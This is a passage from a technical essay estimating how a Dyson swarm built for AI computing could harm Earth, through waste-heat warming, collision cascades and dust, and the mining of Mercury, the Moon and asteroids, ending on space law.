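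Earth could begin to lose its oceans before a runaway greenhouse started. Normally, cold air below the stratosphere freezes out water vapour before it rises further. In a moist greenhouse this no longer happens, so vapour reaches the stratosphere and the planet gradually loses its water to space. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) cites models in which this change occurs at surface temperatures of 332 to 350 K (59 to 77 °C), compared with 288 K (15 °C) today. The loss would be rapid only on a geological timescale, and the heat would kill people and crops long before the water ran out.

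### Aiming, exporting and shielding

To limit the eventual warming to 1 °C, the operators of a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would have to reduce the infrared reaching Earth to about 0.3% of what it would be if the swarm radiated evenly in all directions. They could try several ways of doing this.

Earth stays in one plane as it orbits the Sun, so the shell's radiators could send their heat above and below that plane. A flat radiator emits most strongly perpendicular to its surface and nothing edge-on. Laying all the radiators parallel to Earth's orbital plane would help, but not enough, because those high above the plane would still face Earth at an angle. By a rough calculation, Earth would receive about 40% as much infrared as it would without this arrangement.

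Radiators that emit from only one side would do much better. They would face north when north of the plane and south when south of it, so none of their heat would go directly towards Earth. But radiators on tilted orbits would have to turn over each time their collectors crossed the plane. In a dense swarm, much of the heat would also strike other collectors, which would have to pass it on in the same directions.

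To shed the same heat, a one-sided radiator must have twice the area of a two-sided one or run 19% hotter. Running hotter would reduce the computing an AI could do. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, called the Landauer limit, rises in proportion to temperature, so computers working at that limit would do about 16% less computing if they ran 19% hotter. Today's chips use far more energy than the limit requires, so their losses would depend mostly on how well they tolerate heat.

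Operators of a partial swarm have a reason to radiate heat inwards as well. Wright notes that this can cool the collectors, because some of the heat escapes through gaps on the far side. Keeping heat away from a planet would mean giving up some of that cooling.

Operators could also export the energy as laser or radio beams before it turned into heat. Wright derives the largest share that could leave in this form:

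exported share = 1 − (R* / R)^(2/3)

where R* is the Sun's radius and R the swarm's distance from its centre. At Mercury's distance the limit is 95%. The remaining 5%, radiated evenly, would still add about 18 watts per square metre at Earth, or nearly 5 K before feedbacks. Wright also considers a more practical engine, which converts the light to heat first, and for that the share is about 72%. Exporting energy would therefore help a great deal, but a complete swarm would have to aim its remaining heat as well.

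The swarm could not use the energy it exported, and whoever received the beam would also produce waste heat, though this would barely warm Earth if they were far enough away. A complete shell at Neptune's distance, 30 AU, would warm Earth by only 0.4 K before feedbacks. It would also suit an AI that wanted to compute as much as possible, since colder computers can do more with each joule. By Wright's formula for ideal computers, a shell at 30 AU could do nearly ten times as much computing with the Sun's output as one at Mercury's distance, but it would need about 6,000 times the area.

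If the operators did none of this, someone could shield Earth instead. A swarm at Mercury's distance would look about 45 degrees wide from Earth. A mirror that blocked all of it could be placed 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun, where a steered object can keep pace with the planet. It would have to be about 1.3 million kilometres across, almost as wide as the Sun, with a hole about 27,000 km across to let sunlight through. Made of the thinnest film that Armstrong and Sandberg considered, it would weigh around 10¹⁶ kg, roughly a thirty-millionth of Mercury, which is a negligible amount for a swarm builder. But light pressure would push such a thin film away, so the mirror would have to be heavier or have engines. It would also need several layers, because a single layer would warm up and radiate heat towards Earth.

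A similar mirror would be useless against a complete shell outside Earth's orbit. The heat would come from every direction, so the mirror would have to surround the planet, and it would then trap Earth's own infrared. Only the shell's builders could solve the problem. Wright describes one way to do it with optical circulators, devices that take in light from one direction and send it out in another. In principle, a shell fitted with them could pass the faint light of deep space inwards and send its own heat only outwards. Earth would again face a cold sky, but the builders would have to cover an area billions of times that of the planet with circulators.

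People could also accept the infrared and reduce sunlight to compensate. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, mention reflective particles in the atmosphere, shades in space and moving the planet to a wider orbit. To offset an inner swarm with a covering fraction of 1%, Earth would have to receive 1.4% less sunlight, which plants could probably tolerate. This doesn't work for large swarms, because above a covering fraction of 70% the infrared alone would exceed the power Earth absorbs today, and the planet would be too warm even with no sunlight.

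### Power beamed down to Earth

The owners of a swarm might also want to share their energy with people on Earth. They could beam power to the ground while giving up very little themselves, but Earth would have to radiate all of that power back into space as heat.

Balbi and Lingam studied how long a civilisation can keep increasing its energy use on one planet. Their model adds technology's heat to the energy balance, and the warming follows from the ratio between that heat and absorbed sunlight:

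ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4H / ((1 − α) × S))^(1/4) − 1

H is the heat from technology, S and α are again sunlight and albedo, and T₀ is the surface temperature without the extra heat, 288 K for Earth. They assume that nearly all the energy people use becomes heat, that sunlight and albedo stay constant, and that energy use grows by a fixed percentage each year. They leave out climate feedbacks, so they regard their warming figures as underestimates.

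The formula gave 0.36 K of warming for heat of 1.2 watts per square metre over industrial regions, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. Balbi and Lingam call this good agreement, though the simulated warming was a fifth to a half larger.

They use two warming thresholds. About 6 K might be enough to make the world's ecosystems collapse, and about 42 K would bring the surface to 330 K, the temperature at which a moist greenhouse could begin. They conclude that growth of 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable in less than about 1,000 years.

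Energy use today releases 0.04 watts of heat per square metre. From that level, their formula gives 6 K of warming after roughly 630 years of 1% growth and 42 K after 840. At 2% growth, it would take half as long. Greater efficiency would delay the warming only briefly, since even if technology released a tenth as much heat, 1% growth would cancel that reduction in about 230 years.

The growth rate is the weakest assumption, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge, because nothing guarantees that energy use will grow exponentially for centuries. But the heat needed to cause a given warming doesn't depend on how quickly energy use grows. With the central estimate of feedbacks, 1.16 watts per square metre would warm the surface by 1 °C. Over the whole planet that is 590 terawatts, about 29 times the power people use today and less than two trillionths of the Sun's output.

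Beamed power uses up this allowance faster than solar panels on the ground do. Panels mostly collect light that Earth would have absorbed anyway, and they add heat only because they are darker than the land they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's model, this extra heat is at most about 30% of the power produced. A beam from space brings in energy that would otherwise have missed the planet. If the receivers turned 80% of it into electricity, each useful watt would add 1.25 watts of heat. Beamed power is still better than burning fuel, because it adds no carbon dioxide and the waste heat from generating it stays in space. At today's level of energy use, it would be harmless to the climate.

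Balbi and Lingam point out that a civilisation could escape the limit by moving its energy-intensive work into space, where it can shed far more heat. This is a good argument for putting large data centres in space, as long as the industry there uses little power compared with the Sun's output.

### One million satellites

The satellites companies now plan are tiny on this scale. Van Berkel assumes that an orbital data centre generates 100 kilowatts from panels that convert 30% of the sunlight. A million of them would absorb about 330 gigawatts and give it all off as heat. From 850 km up, Earth fills about a quarter of the sky around a satellite, so about 90 gigawatts would reach the planet if the satellites radiated evenly. Earth absorbs 121 million gigawatts of sunlight. The fleet would add about 0.7 millionths of that amount, or around two millionths if each satellite generated the 250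 kilowatts reported for Starmind. To add 1%, companies would have to launch about 14 billion of the 100-kilowatt satellites.

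## A Dyson swarm that is no longer steered

A swarm must be steered to keep the clear path open and to point its heat away from Earth. Operators could lose control of it in a war or through a software fault, or they could abandon it. Its collectors would then begin to hit one another, as unsteered satellites near Earth would, but about five times as fast and with far less room between them.

### How soon the collectors collide

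In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki estimates how long a typical collector would last before another hit it, if nobody steered and the orbits were random:

time to a collision = P / (2πF) × (d / R) × (v / u) × (A / A₂)

P is the time one orbit takes and F is the covering fraction, which is larger in a denser swarm and makes its life shorter. The ratio d / R compares the thickness of the swarm's shell with its distance from the Sun, and a thicker shell gives the collectors more room. The other two ratios compare the orbital speed v with the speed u at which collectors meet, and the area A of one collector with the target area A₂ that two present to each other. All three ratios are close to 1 in a thick swarm with orbits tilted at every angle, so its lifetime is about P / (2πF).

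For a full swarm at 1 AU, P is one year and F is 1, so the time is 1 / 2π = 0.16 years, or 58 days. With so many collectors, the first crash anywhere in the swarm would come almost at once.

Fragments then speed up the destruction. Lacki simulated this and found that the results roughly follow a second formula:

cascade time = time to a collision / (1 + (u / s)^(5/3) / 80)

Here s is the strength of the collectors, expressed as a speed. Lacki assumes that breaking a collector takes 100 joules per gram, two and a half times the usual figure for satellites, which makes s 0.32 km a second. Collectors at 1 AU would collide at about 30 km a second, 94 times s, and the cascade would destroy most of them in 2.3 days. Most of the first fragments are too small to shatter a collector, but they dig craters in it and throw out larger pieces, some of which are large enough to shatter one.

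The first and third rows below apply the same formulas to other swarms.

| Swarm with random orbits | Typical time to a collision | Cascade time |
|---|---|---|
| Full, at Mercury's distance | 14 days | 6 hours |
| Full, at 1 AU | 58 days | 2.3 days |
| Covering fraction 0.01, at 1 AU | 16 years | 8 months |
| 340 Earth-sized plates, at 1 AU | 1 million years | 41,000 years |

The last swarm is the sparsest that Lacki considers, with just enough plates for distant observers in any direction to see one cross the Sun. Its first crash would probably come within a few thousand years. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, since the simulation treats the swarm as a uniform mixture in which everything collides at the same speed. Even if they are off by a factor of ten, a full swarm would have very little time.

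### Orderly belts

Builders who knew this would put their collectors in orderly orbits. Lacki suggests circular belts, each at its own distance from the Sun, with the tilt changing gradually from one belt to the next. The distances must differ because two circles of the same size centred on the Sun always cross. Collectors in neighbouring belts would move almost in parallel, so the first collisions between them would be gentle.

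This order doesn't make collisions rarer once the belts overlap. It leaves most of the shell empty and crowds the collectors into the rest, which cancels the benefit of their lower speeds. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki 2026), a shorter follow-up, reaches the same conclusion. Low-speed collisions also transfer momentum between belts until collectors with very different tilts mix and collide at full speed. Lacki expects this to take perhaps tens of collision times, or about a year at Mercury's distance.

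Some ways of protecting Earth's sunlight would make collisions more likely. For example, the rings with quarter-year orbits and gaps for the clear path would all be at the same distance from the Sun and cross one another. Each collector would have to reach every crossing at the right moment, and the cascade could begin as soon as the timing slipped.

Belts that don't cross are safe until something disturbs them. At 1 AU, Jupiter's gravity would disturb them in about 150,000 years. It turns circular orbits tilted more than 39 degrees to Jupiter's orbit into long, less tilted ellipses that cut through the other belts. At Mercury's distance, Jupiter and Venus would each take about 600,000 years. But the first collisions could come much sooner in a dense swarm, which may have many millions of belts. These could start to overlap when their orbits departed from perfect circles by less than one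 part in a million.

Sunlight can disturb light collectors even faster. Once control fails, they may tilt in different directions, so the light pushes each one differently. By Lacki's formula, this could rearrange the orbits of Armstrong and Sandberg's half-millimetre sheets in as little as 200 years, and those of their thin film in less than a year. Heat has a weaker effect of the same kind, because a collector warmer on one side recoils slightly from the infrared it emits there.

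One promising exception is a cloud of mirrors so light that they hover on sunlight without orbiting, which McInnes (2026) studied in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*. In a dense cloud the mirrors shade one another, so the push of the light weakens with distance faster than gravity does. A mirror that drifts outwards falls back, and one that drifts inwards is pushed out again, without any steering. But McInnes modelled a uniform cloud on all sides of the Sun, which would leave no opening for Earth. *Dust to Dust* calls the idea elegant, but adds that mirrors that lost their shine or orientation could upset the balance.

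### Where the fragments go

The cascade would grind the collectors down until the pieces were small enough for sunlight to carry away. Light pushes on a grain's surface while gravity pulls on its whole mass, so the push matters more for smaller grains. For a grain of radius r micrometres and density ρ grams per cubic centimetre, Lacki gives the ratio of the two forces as approximately:

push of sunlight / pull of gravity = 0.19 × (3 / ρ) / r

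A grain that starts on a circular orbit escapes if this ratio is above one half, because halving the Sun's effective pull makes the grain's orbital speed equal to its escape speed. The limit is a radius of about 0.4 micrometres for rock and 0.14 for iron. Estimates for natural dust are somewhat higher. *Size distribution of small grains in the inner zodiacal cloud* (Szalay, Pokorný and Malaspina, 2024) puts the limit near 0.5 micrometres, and *Collisional Evolution of the Inner Zodiacal Cloud* (2021) puts it at 1.2. Light pushes only weakly on the very smallest grains, and electric and magnetic forces govern their paths instead.

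Larger grains spiral towards the Sun. When a moving grain re-emits the sunlight it has absorbed, it sends slightly more momentum forwards than backwards, which slows it down. *Modeling and Analysis of Main-Belt Asteroidal Dust Flux and Velocity Distribution* (Sahu and Pabari, 2026) describes this drag as important for particles smaller than about a centimetre, and the solar wind adds roughly 30% to it. Such grains from a swarm at Mercury's distance would move away from Earth and evaporate near the Sun, while those from a shell beyond Earth's orbit, such as Peters's, would cross Earth's orbit on the way in.

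But Lacki finds that in a cloud this dense, collisions outpace the drag, so most grains would shatter again before spiralling far. The same process already happens to natural dust on a small scale, and NASA's Parker Solar Probe has flown through fragments that sunlight is driving out of the solar system.

### What would reach Earth

Suppose that the heavy version of the Mercury swarm, with half the planet's mass, turned entirely into dust and sunlight blew all of it outwards evenly. Earth would intercept the same tiny share of the dust as it does of sunlight:

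1.65 × 10²³ kg × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 7.5 × 10¹³ kg

That is 75 billion tonnes, or about 150 grams for every square metre of the planet. Earth's motion through the dust would raise the figure, perhaps by half. Estimates of the natural infall range from 5 to 300 tonnes a day, according to *Interplanetary Dust Ablation Seeds Silicate Clouds in Exoplanet Atmospheres* (2026), which adopts 50. At that rate, 75 billion tonnes would take about four million years to fall. The full range of estimates gives 0.7 to 41 million years.

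The harm from this would depend on how quickly it arrived. Lacki expects sunlight to remove small grains within about one orbit, which is reasonable for a thin cloud. But sunlight's push on the whole mass of this swarm would be only about 0.0002 times the Sun's gravitational pull on it. A rough calculation suggests that expelling everything would take about 300 years if each ray of light pushed only once.

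The grains would hit the atmosphere at around 45 km a second. Spread over 300 years, their impacts would heat Earth by 0.015 watts per square metre, less than the heat from today's energy use. If they all arrived within 88 days, they would heat Earth by about 20 watts per square metre, or 8% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, but only for those three months.

The loss of sunlight would be far worse. If the sheets were ground into grains half a micrometre in radius, they would have enough area to cover the sky around the Sun several hundred times over. The dust would drift into the clear path, and nobody could steer it out. Earth would lose its direct sunlight even if the operators had kept the path completely clear until they lost control. The planet would be dark but about 24 K warmer if the cloud radiated evenly, as it would be behind a complete swarm with no opening. Three centuries of these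 conditions would end farming and most life that depends on photosynthesis.

The darkness might be much shorter, because grains that collide while moving in different directions cancel some of each other's motion. Much of the dust could therefore fall into the Sun or settle into a flat disc that left most of the Sun visible. Less dust would then reach Earth. But the lost motion would become heat, up to six days' worth of the Sun's output. If the dust released that full amount over a month, Earth would receive about a fifth more energy than usual. Over two days, it would receive nearly four times the usual amount, enough to scorch the land. No published simulation follows a swarm this heavy through to the end, so the outcome could be centuries of darkness, a burst of heat or some of each.

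The swarm of thin film and struts would have only 0.4% of the mass, and its collapse would be correspondingly milder.

| | Half-millimetre sheets | Thin film with struts |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the swarm | 1.65 × 10²³ kg | 6.7 × 10²⁰ kg |
| Dust reaching Earth | 75 billion tonnes | 300 million tonnes |
| Time for sunlight to expel the dust | about 300 years | about 1 year |
| Most heat the crashes could release | 6 days of the Sun's output | half an hour of the Sun's output |

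Even the film would probably block most of Earth's sunlight for about a year. Its dust would also arrive at hundreds of times the rate at which Starmind's satellites would burn up, and some would stay in the stratosphere for years after the Sun reappeared. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about 0.5 °C. Dust differs from sulphur dioxide, and dense dust clumps and falls out faster, but several bad harvests after the dark year still seem likely.

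### Upkeep and dismantling

Fuel need not limit how long operators can steer the swarm. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, report that swarms need constant steering and debris control, but that small collectors can steer with the pressure of sunlight and of their own waste heat. By Lacki's formula, the half-millimetre sheets could change their speed by up to 0.24 km a second each year, far more than they would need to counter the planets' gravity. But the sensors, computers and moving parts on almost every collector would have to keep working. Lacki imagines robots that copy themselves, repair the swarm and recycle its fragments for millions of years. They would still lose the finest dust to sunlight and have to mine material to replace it, and Lacki wonders whether they might evolve to neglect the swarm.

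Other safeguards would delay the swarm's breakdown after control failed. Builders could leave wide gaps between groups of belts, which Lacki calls firebreaks, to keep disorder in one group from spreading to the next. They could fit collectors with hooks, so that any that collided gently would stick together instead of bouncing. They could also keep every orbit within 39 degrees of the planets' plane, though the swarm would then miss the light that leaves the Sun nearer its poles. None of these safeguards would work forever, and a swarm with crossing rings could hardly use firebreaks.

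One of Lacki's options, removing the planets that disturb the swarm, would be disastrous for a spared Earth. Pulling apart a planet like Earth would take only the energy the Sun puts out in a few days, while ejecting Jupiter would take decades' worth. The builders would have little reason to remove Earth if the swarm were at Mercury's distance, because Earth's gravity would need more than a million years to disturb it as much as Jupiter's or Venus's does in 600,000. They would have more reason if the swarm were close to Earth's orbit.

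The safest course would be to take the swarm apart while the steering still worked. If the operators melted the half-millimetre sheets into solid balls two kilometres across, the balls would cover less than a millionth of the sky around the Sun. Even on random orbits, a typical ball would go tens of thousands of years without a collision, compared with two weeks for a sheet. Gathering the material into a single planet would remove the danger altogether. Either job would take the same kind of industry that built the swarm years to complete, so a failing operator could not leave it until the end. Many countries make the owners of nuclear power stations set money aside for decommissioning while the stations are still running. Swarm owners would similarly need to reserve machines and energy, and somebody else would need the right to use them if the owners disappeared.

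## Taking apart Mercury, the Moon and asteroids

Building a large swarm requires raw material, and taking it from planets and moons changes the gravity that shapes Earth's orbit, tides and axial tilt. Moving rock around the inner solar system also creates a more sudden danger, because some of it could hit Earth.

### Mercury's pull on the other planets

Mercury weighs 3.3 × 10²³ kg, about one eighteenth as much as Earth (Smith 2021, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*). That is one six-millionth of the Sun's mass. If builders carried the whole planet out of the solar system, Earth's orbit would widen by about 25 km and the year would lengthen by about ten seconds, changes nobody would notice without instruments.

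They would more likely leave the material close to the Sun. Planets complete their orbits far faster than those orbits change shape, so astronomers often treat a planet as a ring, with its mass spread along its path. *Secular chaos and its application to Mercury* (2013) reports that the pulls between such rings dominate the evolution of the inner planets' orbits. A swarm with Mercury's mass, spread along Mercury's orbit, would be such a ring and would pull on the other planets much as Mercury does now. But Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would surround the Sun on all sides. An even shell pulls on everything outside it as if its mass were at the centre, so Earth would orbit as if the Sun were very slightly heavier, with no separate pull from Mercury.

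Losing Mercury's separate pull might even make the planets' orbits safer. Jacques Laskar and Mickael Gastineau of the Paris Observatory simulated 2,501 versions of the next five billion years, all compatible with what astronomers know about the planets today. *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), a summary by their institute, IMCCE, reports that Mercury's orbit became extremely elongated in about 1% of the runs. In several of these, Mercury hit Venus or the Sun, while Earth's orbit hardly changed. But in one run Mars's orbit stretched too, and the inner solar system became unstable after 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau examined 201 variations of that run. Mars hit Earth in 29 of them, Venus did in 18 and Mercury in one.

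Nearly all of this instability seems to start with Mercury. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) notes that the other collisions in Laskar and Gastineau's runs always happened after Mercury's orbit had become much more elongated. *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the same mechanism and combines new and earlier simulations into a set of 9,601.

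No published study appears to remove Mercury in order to see what would happen to Earth, though several come close:

- *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) followed 1,600 possible futures for five billion years, and Earth's orbit stayed stable in all of them. Where Mercury merged with Venus, the remaining planets were very stable afterwards.
- Clement and Kaib (2017), in *Prevalence of Chaos in Planetary Systems Formed Through Embryo Accretion*, mention in one sentence that the solar system is still chaotic without Mercury. Chaotic means that tiny differences grow until nobody can predict the planets' positions. As they point out, a chaotic system need not be unstable.
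- *Consolidating and Crushing Exoplanets* (2015) added four planets, with a total of four Earth masses, in the region closer to the Sun than half an AU. The orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars were unaffected over 500 million years.
- *The stability of the terrestrial planets with a more massive "Earth"* leaves Mercury out of its model, but uses the model to test a heavier Earth, over at most 100 million years.

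The four added planets are probably the best evidence, since together they had about 72 times Mercury's mass. If adding that much mass so close to the Sun did nothing to Earth's orbit in 500 million years, removing Mercury should affect it very little.

Taking apart half of Mercury could be worse than taking apart all of it. Mercury's elongated orbit slowly turns around the Sun, and so does Jupiter's. If the two orbits turned at the same rate, Jupiter's pulls would build up and stretch Mercury's orbit further. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) gives the rates as 5.58 arcseconds a year for Mercury and 4.25 for Jupiter (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity accounts for only 0.43 of Mercury's rate, yet without it the chance of a collision within five billion years would rise from about 1% to 60%. By a rough calculation, a swarm containing half of Mercury, spread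 around the half that remained, would slow the turning by 0.2 to 0.5 arcseconds a year, which could cancel most or all of relativity's protective effect. Even so, Mercury and Venus would be the planets most at risk, and only in the very distant future.

Mars may matter more to Earth's climate than Mercury does, and it is about twice as heavy. Smith prefers it as a building site, although a swarm of 5.5 billion satellites would use only a tiny fraction of the planet. Kane (2025) studied how Mars's mass affects the slow cycles in Earth's orbit and tilt, which influence the climate. Earlier work had linked Mars to a 2.4-million-year cycle in the shape of Earth's orbit. Taking Mars apart would change such cycles, but over a period much longer than human history.

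### Mining the Moon

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* that SpaceX told investors it intends to build AI satellites there from lunar material, with chips shipped from Earth, and to launch them with an electromagnetic "mass driver". According to David in *Elon Musk wants to put a satellite catapult on the moon*, Musk has written that such a system could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year.

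At Musk's ratio of 100 kilowatts per tonne, building 1,000 terawatts of hardware a year would take ten billion tonnes of material a year. Even if all of it came from the Moon, using up one percent of the Moon's mass would take more than 70 million years. Today's plans therefore pose no threat to the tides. Only an industry that kept doubling, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable for Mercury, could take the Moon apart.

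Taking the Moon apart would warm Earth while the work went on. Lifting all of the Moon's rock against its own gravity takes about 1.2 × 10²⁹ joules. If the machines released a tenth of that amount as waste heat and kept the Moon's surface at 1,000 K, the job would last nearly 200 years. During that time the Moon would glow dull red and add about 0.3 watts per square metre to the power Earth absorbs, which would raise Earth's surface temperature by about a quarter of a degree.

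### Tides without the Moon

The Moon pulls harder on the side of Earth facing it than on the far side. This difference stretches the oceans into two bulges, and coasts pass through them as Earth turns. The size of the effect depends on mass divided by the cube of distance:

- Moon: 7.35 × 10²² kg / (3.84 × 10⁸ m)³ = 1.30 × 10⁻³ kg/m³
- Sun: 1.99 × 10³⁰ kg / (1.50 × 10¹¹ m)³ = 0.59 × 10⁻³ kg/m³

The Moon's effect on the tides is about 2.2 times the Sun's. Tides are highest at new and full moon, when the two line up. Without the Moon, these highest tides would fall to less than a third of their present height. The Sun's tide would remain, with high water at about the same hours every day. Much of the life on tidal shores would lose its habitat. Tides also help mix the deep ocean, so currents could change over centuries, though it is hard to say by how much.

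The tides would weaken as the Moon shrank. This would seriously harm coasts and fisheries, but it would not make Earth uninhabitable.

### The tilt of Earth's axis

Earth's axis is tilted 23.4 degrees, which gives the planet its seasons, and the Moon helps keep this tilt steady. Because Earth spins, it bulges at the equator. The Moon and Sun pull on the bulge, making the axis swing round slowly, like that of a leaning top, about once in 26,000 years. The other planets also tip the plane of Earth's orbit back and forth, and some of the strongest of these movements take about 70,000 years. At present the axis swings round too fast for them to build up a large change in tilt. Without the Moon, each swing round would take about 83,000 years, which is close enough to the timing of the orbital movements for small changes in tilt to add up.

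Laskar, Joutel and Robutel (1993), in *Stabilization of the Earth's obliquity by the Moon*, calculated how Earth's tilt would behave without the Moon. They started Earth at tilts from 0 to 170 degrees, in steps of a tenth of a degree, and followed each case for 18 million years. Today's tilt stays within 1.3 degrees of its average with the Moon, but without it they found a chaotic zone from nearly 0 to about 85 degrees. At 85 degrees, Earth would lie almost on its side, and the poles would receive more sunlight over the year than the equator. In an earlier calculation for a moonless Earth, the tilt moved between 15 and 32 degrees within a million years.

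The axis could eventually tilt anywhere from 0 to 85 degrees, but not necessarily soon. *Obliquity variations of a moonless Earth* (Lissauer, Barnes and Chambers, 2012) simulated the tilt directly for up to four billion years. It typically stayed within a band 20 to 25 degrees wide for hundreds of millions of years. Live Science's *Alien Planets May Not Need Big Moons to Support Life* reports that the tilt never reached 40 degrees in runs of 100 million years. Lissauer and his colleagues concluded that an Earth-like planet doesn't seem to need a large moon to keep its tilt steady enough for advanced life to develop.

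Li and Batygin (2014) showed in *On the Spin-axis Dynamics of a Moonless Earth* that the two results are compatible. Without the Moon, Earth's tilt can wander across the range from 0 to 45 degrees in about 7.5 million years, and across the range from 65 to 85 degrees in about 10 million. But crossing the gap between these ranges takes about two billion years. If the Moon disappeared today, Earth's tilt would start in the lower range and probably stay there for a very long time.

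The smaller swings would still matter. Today's tilt varies by only 2.4 degrees, yet *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2023) notes that this measurably changes ice cover and global temperature. A range of 15 to 32 degrees is seven times as wide. Li and Batygin think it is debatable whether changing tilt would make a planet uninhabitable, but clear that the climate could change drastically. It would change slowly, because the tilt would move no faster than it does now, but the tilt would keep moving in one direction for about ten times as long. The axis would swing round in about 83,000 years and the plane of the orbit in about 70,000, so the two would fall out of step and back again roughly every 450,000 years. The tilt would therefore take a little over 200,000 years to cross the range, or about 13,000 years per degree.

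The Moon will eventually stop stabilizing Earth's axis even if no one takes it apart. It recedes by 3.8 cm a year, and after about 1.5 billion years its pull will be too weak to keep the axis out of the zone where its tilt varies chaotically, according to IMCCE's *The Earth without the Moon*.

Builders could take much of the Moon's rock and still keep most of the Moon's benefits to Earth. The tides and the pull on Earth's bulge, which steadies its axis, both depend on mass divided by distance cubed, so one eighth of the Moon at half its present distance would have the same effects as the whole Moon. A ring of fragments along the Moon's orbit would steady the axis about as well, but it would raise almost no twice-daily tide because it would pull on Earth from all sides at once.

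### Moving asteroids

Asteroids have too little mass to affect Earth's tides or tilt, but one could hit Earth, and that is the danger. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* (1994) that any technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Because large natural impacts are so rare, Sagan and Ostro thought misuse of the technology could easily become the greater risk.

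Consider a stony asteroid one kilometre across that arrives at 20 km a second:

- volume = π/6 × (1,000 m)³ = 5.2 × 10⁸ m³
- mass = 2,600 kg/m³ × 5.2 × 10⁸ m³ = 1.4 × 10¹² kg
- energy = ½ × 1.4 × 10¹² kg × (20,000 m/s)² = 2.7 × 10²⁰ J

The impact of an asteroid one kilometre across would release as much energy as about 65,000 megatons of TNT, or four million Hiroshima bombs. It would devastate an area the size of a large country and could put enough dust into the stratosphere to ruin harvests around the world. Energy rises with the cube of the diameter, so an asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, would release a thousand times as much.

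A small push can put an asteroid on course for Earth if it comes early enough. As a rule of thumb, changing an asteroid's speed along its orbit shifts its later position by about three times the change in speed multiplied by the time. Moving an asteroid by Earth's radius over ten years therefore takes a change of 0.7 cm a second. To hit Earth after the same ten years, one that would have passed at the Moon's distance needs a change of about 40 cm a second. Mining alone could change the speed by more than that. If miners threw one percent of an asteroid's mass off in one direction at 100 metres a second, the rest would recoil at about one metre a second. They would have to plan where their waste went, even if they never meant to move the asteroid.

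Natural asteroids of this size hit Earth about once every 500,000 years. If an industry steered a thousand of them past Earth every year, each one's chance of hitting Earth would have to stay below two in a billion, or accidental impacts would become more common than natural ones. That standard is demanding for any machinery, but miners could make it easier to meet by choosing paths that would miss Earth by a wide margin if the engines failed.

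An asteroid is a poor weapon for states with nuclear missiles because it takes years to arrive, astronomers might see it coming, and a rival could push it back. These drawbacks would protect a spared Earth less, since its people might have no spacecraft able to push an asteroid away. An asteroid headed for Earth would also be harder to pick out among thousands of moving asteroids, especially if crowded orbits had weakened the search from the ground. The same industry could protect Earth from natural impacts, but people would depend on its willingness to do so.

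### Launched loads that miss

Earth is far enough from Mercury to be safe from most of the material a launcher there might lose. Rock must leave Mercury's surface at about 4.3 km/s to escape the planet, but at 9 or 10 km/s to reach Earth's orbit directly. Loads that barely escaped would stay near Mercury's orbit unless repeated encounters with planets scattered them outwards, which would usually take millions of years.

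The Moon is a more troublesome place for a launcher, because a load needs only 2.4 km a second to escape and may end up on a long orbit around Earth if it misses its target. More than fifty years ago, the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed throwing baseball-sized pieces of ore, and he and his colleagues believed that a launcher several kilometres long could deliver 600,000 tons a year, David writes. If one piece in a thousand went astray, that would be about a million a year. They would burn up if they hit the atmosphere, but at 11 km a second a half-kilogram piece could shatter a 750 kg satellite. However, they would be spread over a far larger region than the debris in low Earth orbit.

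Musk's ten billion tonnes a year would make two billion satellites of five tonnes each. If one in a million missed and hit Earth's atmosphere, that would be 2,000 a year, each with the energy of about 70 tonnes of TNT. Most would break up high in the air, as natural objects with similar energy do, though dense parts could reach the ground. Someone who meant harm could send a solid 1,000-tonne load, which would arrive within days with about as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

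### Size and timing

The table ranks these harms by how bad they could be, with the worst at the top.

| Cause | How soon people would feel it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 1 km or more sent towards Earth | Usually years after the push | Worldwide crop failure, or mass extinction if it is much larger |
| Loss of the Moon's hold on the axis | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of years | Large shifts in climate and ice cover |
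| Loss of the Moon's tides | As the Moon shrinks | Highest tides reduced by more than two-thirds |
| Stray loads from a lunar launcher | Days to years | Damaged satellites and occasional damage on the ground, or a city if aimed |
| Removal of Mercury | Hundreds of millions of years, if ever | Probably none |

Diverting an asteroid would also take the least effort. If they started ten years ahead, miners could turn a near miss into an impact by ejecting less than 0.01% of a kilometre-wide asteroid's mass at 100 metres a second. To remove the Moon's influence, they would have to take apart the whole Moon, which has 50 billion times the asteroid's mass.

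## What the present ban on appropriating space forbids and what it leaves out

The main rules come from the Outer Space Treaty, which 118 states have joined, and a handful of later agreements, written with rockets, satellites and Moon landings in mind. A state would break several treaties if it deliberately steered an asteroid into another country, but it might break none, or at least none that a court could easily enforce, if its companies darkened that country as a side effect of collecting energy.

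### Sunlight and the ban on taking places

Article II stops states from appropriating places in space, so it doesn't cover sunlight. Article I leaves all states free to use outer space, and every satellite with solar panels relies on that freedom. Many governments also hold that using space includes keeping what one extracts there. A 2015 US law lets American companies own material they mine from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. More than 50 states have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring the Moon, and agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The usual comparison is with fishing, where a crew owns its catch without owning the sea. The operator of a solar collector would likewise own the energy it collects without owning any part of the Sun.

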